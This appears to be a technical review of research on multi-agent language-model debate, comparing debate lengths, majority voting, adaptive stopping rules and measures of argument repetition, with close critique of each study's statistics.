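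The samples are also small. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond after two exchanges, both in debates designed to stop there and in longer debates cut short. Accuracy was 43.33% in the first case and 48.67% in the second. The gap between these two measurements of the same thing is more than ten times the overall difference between their long and short debates. On four of their five benchmarks, every average is a multiple of two-thirds of a percentage point. Three runs of 50 questions would produce that pattern, although they report five runs. If the samples were that small, GPT-4.1's advantage from long debate on GSM8K is seven answers out of 150.

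Because the error ranges overlap, stopping early could lower accuracy by a point or two, and these experiments might not detect it. Stopping early clearly saved tokens, between two-thirds and four-fifths of them for every model and benchmark. Anyone who favors the longer debate has to show that it improves accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens, and the Liverpool results contain little evidence of this except for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

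Another weakness is that researchers often pick the best length after seeing the scores. If five lengths are equally good and each score has a random error of about one point, the highest score will be, on average, 1.2 points too high. In the cultural study, the scores ranged over only 1.2 points, so they are very weak evidence that one exchange is better than five. The same caution applies to the 50-question pilot by Xu and colleagues, which pointed to about three exchanges.

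Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they ran new short debates as well as truncating the long ones. Their broader finding also doesn't depend on picking the best number of exchanges, since accuracy was about the same after one, two, three and four. Ferreira and colleagues found nearly the same plateau with different models and larger numbers of answers.

Some studies may underrate long debates because each exchange makes the prompt longer, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their agents ran out of room and returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. One Qwen model scored 24% on GPQA Diamond with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with a limit of 131,000. Ferreira's team repeated the affected runs for their main comparisons. In a study that doesn't check for this problem, accuracy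 could fall in later rounds simply because the agents have no space left to answer.

The difference between two exchanges and 13 is much clearer in the evidence than the difference between one and two. In Ferreira and colleagues' teams, the second exchange raised scores by almost a point on both kinds of mathematics but lowered them by 1.4 points on commonsense questions. A second exchange is easier to justify for calculations, where an agent may need to correct one step before it can see the next mistake, and in debates where each agent reads responses from only a few others at a time.

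## The case for voting without any exchange

In most of the tests so far, the first exchange looked worthwhile. *Debate or Vote*, by Choi and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues instead that agents might as well skip it and vote on their first answers, because most of the gain credited to debate comes from having several answers to count. Choi and colleagues support this with a mathematical model and experiments on seven benchmarks.

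### Reading as counting

In the model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those, which gives the same chance.) When the agent reads replies, it adds one to an answer's weight for each reply that gave that answer:

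αₜ(k) = αₜ₋₁(k) + cₜ(k)

Here αₜ(k) is the weight of answer *k* after exchange *t*, and cₜ(k) is the number of replies giving *k* that the agent has just read. Each of these replies adds one to the count, whether it is a careful proof or a lucky guess. All the agents start with the same weights, and each agent reads every reply, including its own.

Suppose an agent has weight 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It reads one reply from an identical agent. With probability 2/3 the reply is right, the weights become 3 and 1, and the belief rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 the reply is wrong, the weights become 2 and 2, and the belief falls to 1/2. The average belief after the reply is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

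A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Belief is a martingale here because the replies come from agents with the same weights as the agent reading them, so right and wrong replies arrive in the proportions that agent already expects. Any single debate may move belief towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays at 2/3 after one exchange or 13.

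### Why the vote gains when the beliefs do not

Three such agents voting on their first answers are right 74.1% of the time, while each alone is right 66.7% of the time. Voting improves accuracy because two agents who are right outvote one who is wrong.

If each of the three agents then counts all three answers and replies again, each is still right two-thirds of the time on average, but the vote is right only 72.4% of the time, because reading the same replies makes their errors coincide more often. The exchange also doubles the number of generations to six. A vote among six independent answers, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 79.0% of the time.

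On these premises, the best number of exchanges is zero, and any money left over should buy more answers. If agents give the right answer more often than any other, a large enough vote will almost certainly find it, even if each agent is right well under half the time. But that can take many agents. With four options and a ten-point lead for the right answer, Choi and colleagues' general guarantee applies only above 400 agents. If a wrong answer leads, adding votes makes the vote more likely to choose wrongly.

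### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested teams of five identical agents on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two sets of commonsense questions, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent read every other agent's responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
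| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 exchanges | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 exchanges | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 exchanges | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting also beat debates in which agents read only some of the other agents' replies, or in which a central agent combined the replies. With larger models, the methods scored nearly the same. On the four benchmarks used to test them, three GPT-4 agents scored within a point of their first vote after one exchange.

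Voting's lead in the Qwen average comes entirely from the 100 arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and two exchanges of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the same debate setup averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two and a half points when arithmetic is excluded. In M3MAD-Bench, however, three-agent debates beat a vote among five answers on four of five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

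Some of the earlier evidence for debate may come from faulty marking. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers on GSM8K by the method Du and colleagues had used, which missed many correct answers, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

The experiments support the advice to vote better than they support the martingale model. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and found mostly flat lines, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The lines also appear to start after the first exchange, so they leave out the biggest change. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right, while the first point on Qwen's arithmetic line is 54.0%. Reading the other answers seems to have caused that drop, which a model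 of neutral mixing does not predict.

A more direct test supports the theory. It used debates on formal logic in which each agent read only some of the others. The next exchange was rerun five times from the same point, and accuracy before and after it never differed by more than 2.3 points.

The researchers also tried to steer debates towards the right answer. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average after five exchanges from 70.8% to 82.9%, but it requires knowing the answer in advance. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the right one. They improved on ordinary debate, reaching 76.3% at best, but still fell just short of the plain vote. So agents often find right answers during a debate, but the group has difficulty keeping them.

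### Can agents recognise a good argument?

The weakest premise is that agents only count each other's answers. In the treasure-chest problem, Agent B's working led Agent C to correct itself. In the counting model, that working would have counted as one vote, the same as Agent A's wrong answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as the case where agents have no such ability, and ask what has to be added for debate to beat a vote. Some agent must propose the right answer, and the group must then pick it out even when most agents disagree. They call the share of questions where someone is right but the vote is wrong *recoverable headroom*. Debate's gain over the first vote is then:

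gain = headroom recovered + new right answers − right votes spoiled

In one of their runs, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 300 questions from a range of subjects. On 35 of these, the vote was wrong even though at least one agent was right. Five exchanges corrected 16 of the 35, plus two questions that no agent had got right, but also turned six correct votes wrong. The net gain was 12 questions, or four percentage points.

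To test directly whether agents recognise right answers, they took saved debates that contained both right and wrong answers and changed only what one agent read from its peers. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, on average across two models and two benchmarks. On its own, this gain is weak evidence of recognition, because an agent that only counted votes would also move towards an answer with three more of them.

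A better test showed agents their peers' reasoning with the stated answers removed, and matched correct and incorrect reasoning for length. Correct reasoning would help an agent that believed everything about as much as incorrect reasoning would hurt it. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, correct reasoning helped more than incorrect reasoning hurt. Each combination had only 50 debates, but this is fairly good evidence that agents respond to the quality of an argument as well as to its conclusion.

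Zhao and colleagues then measured how much each exchange contributed. They applied the same final step at every stage, a vote in which a model broke ties, and averaged the results over four Qwen3-4B teams and five benchmarks.

| Exchanges | Final answer right | At least one agent right | All agents agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5% | 84.0% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| 2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
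| 3 | 78.5% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 79.6% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 79.3% | 95.8% |

Exchange helped here, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the first exchange. After that, right answers held by a minority began to disappear faster than the group adopted them. By the fifth exchange, there were fewer questions on which at least one agent had the right answer than before the debate. If agents can recognise good arguments about as well as these did, one to three exchanges is a sensible range, and a longer debate mostly discards alternatives.

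The ability varies between models and tasks. Debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B, an older model, gained almost nothing over the first vote. Teams using OLMo3-7B had 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom on a set of mathematics problems, but every team scored lower after debating than on its first vote. Choi and colleagues' main results come from the older generation of models, so their premise may fit those agents better than newer ones.

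Agents could also favour right answers without following any argument, if the agents that are right are more confident. If a right reply in the two-agent example adds two to its answer's weight and a wrong reply adds only one, the reader's expected belief in the right answer rises from 66.7% to 70%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, that expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round if more confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight.

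Ordinary models tend to be confident even when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state its confidence accurately and to use its peers' confidence. They also started each debate with the five most varied of ten answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.7% in ordinary debate, 90.8% by voting and 93.2% in debate with both changes. Voting appears to have used the untrained model, so part of the improved debate's lead over voting may come from the training rather than the exchange. The varied start makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, but it does not alter the martingale.

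According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. One of their results is that a round containing an answer strongly consistent with the truth leads to a more accurate next round than one without it. This competing theory supports debate less than it seems to, because the same result holds for agents that only count replies, since reading a right reply always raises an agent's belief in the right answer. The practical question is whether right replies influence agents more than wrong ones do.

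### Teams of different models

The martingale result for individual agents assumes identical agents. Suppose instead that one agent gives the right answer a weight of 2 and the wrong answer a weight of 1, while another agent does the reverse. After both have counted both replies, the first agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 2/3 to 3/5 and the second's rises from 1/3 to 2/5, so their average is still 1/2. Choi and colleagues show that the average expected belief stays the same in any mixed team whose members read everyone and have equal total weights, because the stronger agents' losses cancel out the weaker agents' gains.

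Pham and colleagues' two unequal Llama models did not behave like this, since the weaker one gained far more from the first exchange than the stronger one lost. Either recognition or stubbornness could explain the difference. If the better agent starts with weights of 20 and 10, its belief hardly moves, and the average belief rises from 50% to 52.8% even though both agents are still only counting.

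ICLR Blogposts reports larger gains from mixing. On MMLU, debates among three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% and among three copies of Llama3.1-70b 84.2%, while debates among one GPT and two Llamas scored 88.2%. However, replacing one of three GPTs with a Claude Haiku model lowered the score to 70.0%. The same mixed teams were not also tested with a vote, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the debate or only from combining different models. Ferreira and colleagues did compare the two methods on mixed teams and found no advantage for debate. Li and colleagues found that different models often reason in much the same way, and that mixing them usually did not improve results. Having a mixed team is therefore a better reason to hold a vote than to add an exchange, unless there is evidence that the models can correct one another.

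### When each agent knows something different

The case for voting is weakest when no single agent has enough information to answer. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong answer and the private facts, put together, reveal the right one. More independent votes on such a task would only confirm the wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapted these tasks for language models in its benchmark, HiddenBench. An agent with the shared facts and one private fact should be unable to find the answer, while an agent with all the facts should find it before any discussion.

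Agents need to exchange information when each holds only part of the evidence, but the exchange often fails. *Consilience* (2026) describes tests of 15 models on HiddenBench in which some groups agreed on a wrong answer even though their members together had all the evidence they needed.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation. They asked each agent for its answer twice, once for the group and once in a query that nobody else would see. An agent *withholds* dissent when it privately disagrees with the majority but publicly states the majority's answer. In their model, a correct minority can grow only if the withholding rate stays below

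c* = γ / (γ + a)

where *γ* measures how much more often agents who see disagreement move to the right answer than away from it, and *a* is how often an agent that goes along with the majority also adopts its answer privately. If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 55%. In tests with nine models, discussion generally helped less the further a team's withholding rose above its own limit. When the researchers forced agents always to state the majority's answer, the gain almost vanished.

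Selective sharing of evidence is also an obstacle. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less dissent than GPT-4o-mini, but they tended to share only the clues that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

For tasks like these, the number of exchanges should depend on how much information the agents need to share. Mansuri and colleagues let an agent reveal at most one private clue per round. Under that rule, an agent with three clues needs three rounds to state them, and the other agents need a fourth to act on the last clue. A limit of one or two exchanges could end the discussion before the group has seen all the evidence. Agents that can share everything in their first message may need only one exchange.

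## The case for letting each debate decide when to stop

A fixed number of exchanges treats all questions alike, although agents agree on most immediately and argue over only a few. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions, give matching initial answers to 80 and need three exchanges to agree on each of the other 20. Counting the initial answers, running three exchanges on every question takes 1,200 generations. Running one takes 600 but cuts off the 20 debates that needed more. Ending each debate when the agents agree takes 480 and gives every debate the exchanges it needs.

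These proportions are realistic for an easy benchmark. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *HCP-MAD* that two different models gave the same first answer to 80% of MMLU questions. The other 20% used about three-fifths of all the tokens.

Early stopping is nearly as old as debate between language models. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, from 2023, the judge could end a debate when it saw a correct solution. Liang and colleagues tried this on Chinese sentences that are easy to translate too literally, such as one about "eating up" an enemy division, which means destroying it. Most debates ended after one iteration. The longer ones were about sentences whose translations human raters scored lower, which suggests that the judge allowed more time for harder sentences.

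Liang and colleagues also made the judge answer after a fixed number of iterations. Translations were best after one iteration, but still not as good as when the judge could choose when to stop. However, this comparison used an automatic quality score, and they say such scores barely reflect the small differences in wording that these sentences test.

### Wald's test, step by step

In May 2026, Morandi, at Cisco, proposed a more formal rule adapted from the sequential probability ratio test. The statistician Abraham Wald developed that test in the 1940s as a way to decide, as data arrive, whether there are enough to draw a conclusion. Clinical trials use the same idea.

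After each round, a judge model reads the agents' latest positions and gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely they agree. There are two possible explanations for the scores: the agents have converged, or they have not. Each explanation has a curve, *f*₁ for convergence and *f*₀ for no convergence, giving the likelihood of every score. The rule compares the two likelihoods for each score and adds up the results:

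Λ = Σ log[f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

A positive total favours convergence. The debate stops when the total reaches an upper threshold *A* or a lower threshold *B*:

A = log[(1 − β) / α]  B = log[β / (1 − α)]

Here α is the tolerated chance of declaring convergence when there is none, and β is the tolerated chance of the opposite mistake. If both are 5%, *A* is log(0.95/0.05) = log 19, or about 2.94, and *B* is about −2.94. The debate then stops once the scores are 19 times as likely under one explanation as under the other. The program accepts the agents' answer if the total reaches *A*. If the total falls to *B*, the program reports no consensus, and the question can go to a stronger model or a person. If the total reaches neither, the debate ends after eight rounds.

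For a simulation, Morandi used curves with an average score of 0.67 for convergence and 0.37 for no convergence. With those curves and natural logarithms, each score adds

−0.577 + 2.5 log s − 3 log(1 − s)

In a hypothetical debate on a multiple-choice question, two agents first choose B and one chooses C. After one exchange, all three choose B, but for different reasons. After a second exchange, they also agree on the reason.

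| Round | Judge's score | Added to the total | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.78 | −0.78 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.65 | +1.50 | 0.72 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.75 | +2.86 | 3.58 | Stop and accept B |

A score of 0.85 in the first round would have added 4.71 and ended the debate before any exchange. A score of 0.20 would have subtracted 3.93 and also ended it, with a verdict of no consensus.

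Stopping at a low first score is a weakness. The agents in the treasure-chest problem began with three different numbers, which could easily have scored 0.20, yet they all reached the right answer after two exchanges. Wald's test assumes that the scores repeatedly measure something that does not change, but a debate is meant to change it. Morandi simulated scores that partly depend on the previous round's, and the error rates rose only to about 7%. But that simulation does not cover debates that begin in disagreement and end in agreement.

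### When the judge's score carries no information

Morandi also tested the rule on real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 serving as the judge too. The table compares the rule with a plain vote and with debates of four exchanges, on up to 200 questions per benchmark.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K model calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
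| Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Four exchanges | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

With the test, debates on GSM8K used nearly three-quarters fewer calls than the fixed debates. On MMLU, they used more than twice as many, because 99.5% of them ran to the eight-round limit.

The difference came from the judge's scores. Morandi fitted new curves for each benchmark from 40 separate questions, this time sorting the debates by whether their final answer was right. On GSM8K, the scores averaged 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. On MMLU, they averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, so they could not be used to tell the two apart, and the total hardly changed.

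Morandi considers this a useful warning because the problem shows up in the 40 questions, before anyone pays for the full run. That is fair, but the warning is based on very little data. At these accuracies, 40 questions should produce only two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably one or none on GSM8K.

None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant. The plain vote used the least compute on both benchmarks and scored at least as well as the other methods, so these results give no reason to hold a debate, whatever the stopping rule.

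### Other signs that a debate is over

Simpler rules use only the agents' answers. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared several of them on the same debates, which lasted up to five rounds. One rule stops the debate when more than half the agents agree, and another when all of them do. A third uses entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread and is zero when all the agents agree. It stops the debate when entropy falls below a limit that rises with the number of agents.

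With four answer options and three agents, the entropy limit is about 0.69 bits. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so all three must agree to end the debate. With seven agents, the limit is 1.25 bits, and a four-to-three split is enough. A split of four, two and one is not enough, although the leading answer still has four supporters. With ten options, the limit for seven agents rises to about 2.1 bits, and they can stop when split three, two and two, even though no answer has a majority.

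No stopping rule was best on every test. Stopping at a majority worked well on yes-or-no questions, and waiting for unanimity worked well on MMLU with five agents. The entropy rule did well on a ten-option test with seven agents, where it also generally used fewer tokens than the majority rule. On questions about contracts, Qwen2.5 and GPT-5-mini each did better alone than in three-agent debates under the majority rule.

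Agents can also get stuck without agreeing. In HCP-MAD, two different models first answer independently, and the program stops if they agree. Otherwise they criticise each other's reasoning until they agree, reach a round limit, swap answers twice in a row, or both repeat their own answers twice in a row. If they still disagree, further agents vote, some starting afresh and others reviewing the debate.

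Liu and colleagues also ran their system without the checks for swapping and repetition. On MMLU, the checks cut average token use from 2,753 to 1,977, with accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 54.0% with the checks and 51.5% without them, a difference of five questions out of 198.

But swapping does not always mean a debate has failed. In the paint problem from *From Soliloquy to Agora*, the two teams swapped positions twice before agreeing. HCP-MAD's rule would have ended that debate one exchange too soon and sent the question to a vote.

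A stopping rule can also accept lasting disagreement as a result. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), 12 simulated jurors deliberate for up to 150 turns, but the jury is hung if nobody changes sides in three votes in a row, which takes 36 turns. Juries of GPT-4o agents stopped after an average of 44 to 64 turns, depending on the conditions, so some juries changed few votes before the final 36 turns. Juries of Llama-4-Scout agents changed their votes more and took 60 to 72 turns.

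Rules of this kind seem to give ambiguous material more rounds. In *SMADE-IE* (2026), where agents debate which names and relations a text contains, debates averaged 1.75 rounds on one of the simpler datasets and 2.76 on a more ambiguous one. Because the limit was three rounds, stopping early saved little on the ambiguous dataset.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proposed a different adaptive rule. Seven copies of a model debate how to judge a piece of work, for up to ten exchanges. After each exchange, the researchers count how many copies are right on each question and compare the distribution of these counts with the one from the previous exchange. They stop the debate when the distribution has changed very little twice in a row.

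This rule stopped debates after two to eight exchanges and lost at most about one percentage point compared with running all ten. However, counting how many judges are right requires knowing the correct answers, and the rule sets only one stopping point for each model and dataset. It can therefore be used to choose a fixed length from a sample with known answers, but not to decide whether a particular debate needs another exchange.

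### A fixed stop against adaptive stops

Wang and colleagues in Liverpool made the most direct comparison, using the eight copies of GPT-4o-mini described earlier. They tested all three rules in the table with the same random choice of peers and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always after two exchanges | 77.33% | 12,360 |
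| When the majority answer is stable | 76.13% | 13,820 |
| When the majority is stable and uncertainty is low | 77.20% | 18,600 |

The uncertainty rule used most of its extra tokens on hard questions, as intended. On GPQA Diamond, it used twice as many tokens as the fixed stop but scored only 44.0%, compared with 43.3% for the fixed stop. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it used nearly 50% more tokens and scored 62.7%, compared with 65.3%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

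The test was less favourable to adaptive stopping than it looks. Both adaptive rules required two stable steps in a row, so they could stop no earlier than the fixed debates, which ended after the second exchange. This meant they could never save tokens by ending an easy debate sooner. HCP-MAD saves the most tokens on easy debates. It skips the debate whenever the first two answers match, which halved its token use on MMLU with no real change in accuracy.

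The Liverpool result is therefore good evidence against continuing past the second exchange on disputed questions, at least with GPT-4o-mini. The Liverpool study did not test stopping as soon as the first answers agree, which would take less computation. Wang and colleagues also did not try the adaptive rules on GPT-4.1, the one model that clearly gained from longer debate in school mathematics.

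### Agreement is not correctness

The main objection to these rules is that most of them detect when agents agree or stop changing their answers, and neither means that the answer is right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their uncertainty measure, which combines the spread of answers with the share of agents that have just changed theirs. If eight agents split evenly between two answers and none of them changes, the measure is about 0.17, well below the limit of 0.33 for stopping.

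When HCP-MAD's two models agreed at once on an MMLU question, they were right 92% of the time. But they agreed so often that the other 8% made up nearly half of the system's wrong answers, and its stopping rule prevents any debate on those questions.

A longer debate would not necessarily have corrected them. When Liu and colleagues made the models keep debating after they had agreed, accuracy on MMLU rose only from 86.30% to 86.36%, and on GPQA Diamond it fell. Agreement is imperfect evidence that an answer is right, but it can still be a good reason to stop if the agents are unlikely to find their mistake by continuing.

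The reply works better for different models than for copies of one. HCP-MAD's accuracy on MMLU fell to 82.8% when identical models replaced the mixed pair. Agreement and accuracy also tend to rise together in the early rounds. In the pilot by Xu and colleagues, both rose and then levelled off by the fourth round. But those are averages over many questions, and they do not show that any particular agreed answer is right.

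A debate can also stabilize on a bad result. In Hu, Tan and colleagues' experiments on one benchmark, after two exchanges either none or seven of the judges were right on most questions. On another benchmark, debates among Llama judges stopped after seven exchanges with 73.7% accuracy, compared with 74.0% after ten. The stopping rule succeeded by its own standard, because stopping early barely changed accuracy, but a plain majority vote had scored 81.8%.

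#### Training a moderator on right answers

A different reply is to train the stopping decision on whether the answers are correct. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read the latest answers of two debaters and then continue the debate or stop it and give a final answer. During training, the moderator received one reward for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer or continuing when neither did, another for giving the right answer itself, and a third for using the required format.

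With Llama-3.1-8B as both debaters and moderator, the trained system averaged 57.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ordinary debate with a majority vote. The moderator had two jobs, deciding when to stop and choosing the answer, and the researchers also tested each one separately. When the moderator only decided when to stop, and a majority vote chose the answer, the average was 52.3%. When it only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, the average was 51.9%. Better timing alone therefore barely raised the average, and the 5.3-point gain appeared only when the same moderator did both jobs.

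Most of the improvement seems to come from the moderator recognising a right answer while it is available. Before training, the moderator gave a wrong final answer on 185 questions for which a debater had already found the right one; after training, it did so on 45. The moderator trained only on GSM8K and MMLU but also improved results on three other benchmarks, so it had learned more than patterns specific to its training benchmarks.

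#### Acting only when past debates support it

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to limit the chance of acting on a wrong answer. After each round, their system averages the agents' probabilities for each option. It notes the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the second, then finds the most similar debates in a collection with known answers. From those it calculates a cautious estimate of the chance that the current answer is right:

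L = q − b − √[log(Tm / δ) / 2k]

Here *q* is the share of the *k* similar debates whose answer was right, and *b* allows for differences between those debates and the current one. The last term allows for chance and depends on the maximum number of rounds *T*, the number *m* of values of *k* that the system tries, and the tolerated probability δ that the estimate is too high. If *L* is high enough, the system acts on the answer. If not, the agents debate for another round. If *L* is still too low after the fourth round, the question goes to a person.

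Suppose 92% of 512 similar debates were right and *b* is five percentage points. With the study's settings, the last term is about 7.7 points, which leaves an estimate of 79%. The system required 67% on MMLU-Pro, so it would act.

On that benchmark it acted on 71% of the questions, after an average of 2.2 rounds, and was right on 94% of those. But its guarantee was very loose. It allowed wrong actions on up to 38% of all questions, although accepting every final answer would have produced errors on only about 16%. On all six benchmarks, the guarantee allowed more errors than accepting every final answer would have produced. A much stricter guarantee would prevent the system from acting, because with 512 similar debates the estimate can never exceed about 92%, even if all of them were right.

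The guarantee also holds only if *b* is large enough and two numbers can adequately summarise a debate. When the researchers tuned a simple confidence threshold to act on the same share of questions, its accuracy was within half a point of their system's. They accept this, but argue that the benefit of their system is being able to set the tolerated risk in advance instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

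The trained moderator, the cautious estimate and Morandi's calibration all need a set of similar questions with known answers. Policy debates have no such set, so a stopping rule for them can use only the agents' positions and arguments. A rule based only on positions would have ended Qian's debate about university education at once, before one of the models rewrote its reasons.

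## Do later rounds add arguments or repeat them?

To judge whether another round of debate on an open question is worthwhile, someone has to compare what the agents write in that round with what they wrote before.

A later turn can repeat an earlier claim word for word, paraphrase it, or restate it in order to rebut or refine it. Only the rebuttal or refinement adds anything. Suppose agents are debating whether a city should make its buses free, and one has argued that fares pay for a third of the service. "A third of the cost comes from passengers" paraphrases that claim, while "Parking charges could replace the money from fares" answers it. A program that looks for similar sentences may flag both as repetition.

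### Measuring how close a claim is to an earlier one

Lai used such a program on debates between four models. A language model first extracts one to four claims from each speech. An embedding model then turns each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists and is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. For every new claim, the program finds the highest similarity to any claim from an earlier speech, and it averages these maximums over the speech:

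S = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(cᵢ, pⱼ)

The *c*'s are the *n* claims in the current speech, and the *p*'s are all the claims from earlier speeches. The table shows the formula applied to a speech in the bus debate, using invented similarity scores.

| New claim | Earlier: free buses would take cars off the road | Earlier: fares pay for a third of the service | Earlier: poorer residents depend on buses | Highest |
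|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fares, more people would leave their cars at home | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Parking charges could replace the money from fares | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Buses would leave stops sooner if nobody had to pay | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The speech scores (0.88 + 0.74 + 0.48) / 3 = 0.70. This averages the scores of a repetition, a rebuttal and a new argument, so it cannot show on its own how much of the speech was repetition.

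### Eight speeches on 71 motions

Lai had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate the 71 motions in each of six languages, which gave 426 debates. Each debate had two openings, two rebuttals, two cross-examination speeches and two closings, in that order, and every speech had four or five sentences. The average score was 0.66 in English and 0.71 in Chinese, the only language that scored above English with all three embedding models Lai tried.

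The score rose as the debates went on, but it would rise even if nobody repeated anything, because each new claim has more earlier claims to resemble. Suppose all the earlier claims are unrelated to the new one, and their similarities to it are random numbers between 0.3 and 0.7. With four earlier claims, the highest similarity would average 0.62. With 27, about as many as come before the eighth speech, it would average 0.69.

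When Lai compared languages with the number of earlier claims fixed at five or ten, Chinese debates still scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than English ones. Lai reports no similar check on the rise in scores from speech to speech, so that rise is weak evidence that later speeches repeat more.

The same problem affects *Interaction Theater* (2026), which measured new words in 20,000 comment threads written by agents. On average, 32.3% of the words in the 15th comment were new to the thread, compared with 9.7% in the 30th. Even an original argument consists mostly of common words, so the share of new words would fall in any long thread.

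Human annotators gave a better measure of repetition by comparing 200 English and Chinese claims with their closest earlier matches. After weighting the sample to represent all the debates, Lai estimated that 21% of English claims and 17% of Chinese claims substantially repeated an earlier one. Most claims in an eight-speech debate were therefore new or at least changed an earlier claim, and some of the repeated ones may have served as rebuttals.

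The annotators' labels agreed only weakly with the similarity scores (rank correlation 0.195, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because a claim can resemble another while rebutting or extending it. Lai had another model classify 200 pairs from the most similar tenth. It labelled 28.5% as plain restatement, 35% as rebuttal or response and 36.5% as refinement or extension. A person checked only 20 of these labels.

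Chinese claims were about twice as likely as English ones to fall in the most similar tenth (13.7% against 6.3%), but only 17% of the Chinese pairs there were labeled plain restatements, compared with 40% of the English pairs. Multiplying the two shares gives about 2.3% of all Chinese claims and 2.5% of all English claims. On these figures, the Chinese debates had no more plain restatements in that tenth, despite their higher similarity scores.

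The similarity score is somewhat related to debate quality. A separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10 without knowing which models had written them. Among debates on the same motion, a similarity score 0.01 higher was associated with a grade 0.16 points lower for how well the arguments developed and 0.10 points lower for the quality of the final arguments. Lai treats the score as a way to monitor many debates at once and advises against using it to decide when to stop a debate.

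### How soon the new material runs out

On 20 motions, Lai also had the judge grade the debates after four, six and eight speeches. The final arguments already averaged about 8.2 out of 10 after four speeches, and the later gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two models gave the first four speeches and two others gave the last four, so even new speakers brought no measurable improvement. The test was not sensitive, though, because such high scores at the halfway point left little room for later ones to rise.

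When all the agents have the same evidence, they can run out of new arguments in the first exchange. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 judge whether a given text supported a claim. One acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. They judged independently, then read one another's arguments and judged again.

Ji measured how far each second argument was from the closest material in the first round, on a scale where zero means the same content. Across about 61,000 second arguments, the median distance was 0.068, and one in 20 exceeded 0.347. The second arguments were typically closer to something a peer had written (0.088) than to the agent's own first argument (0.145). This suggests some borrowing, but having two peers also makes a close match more likely.

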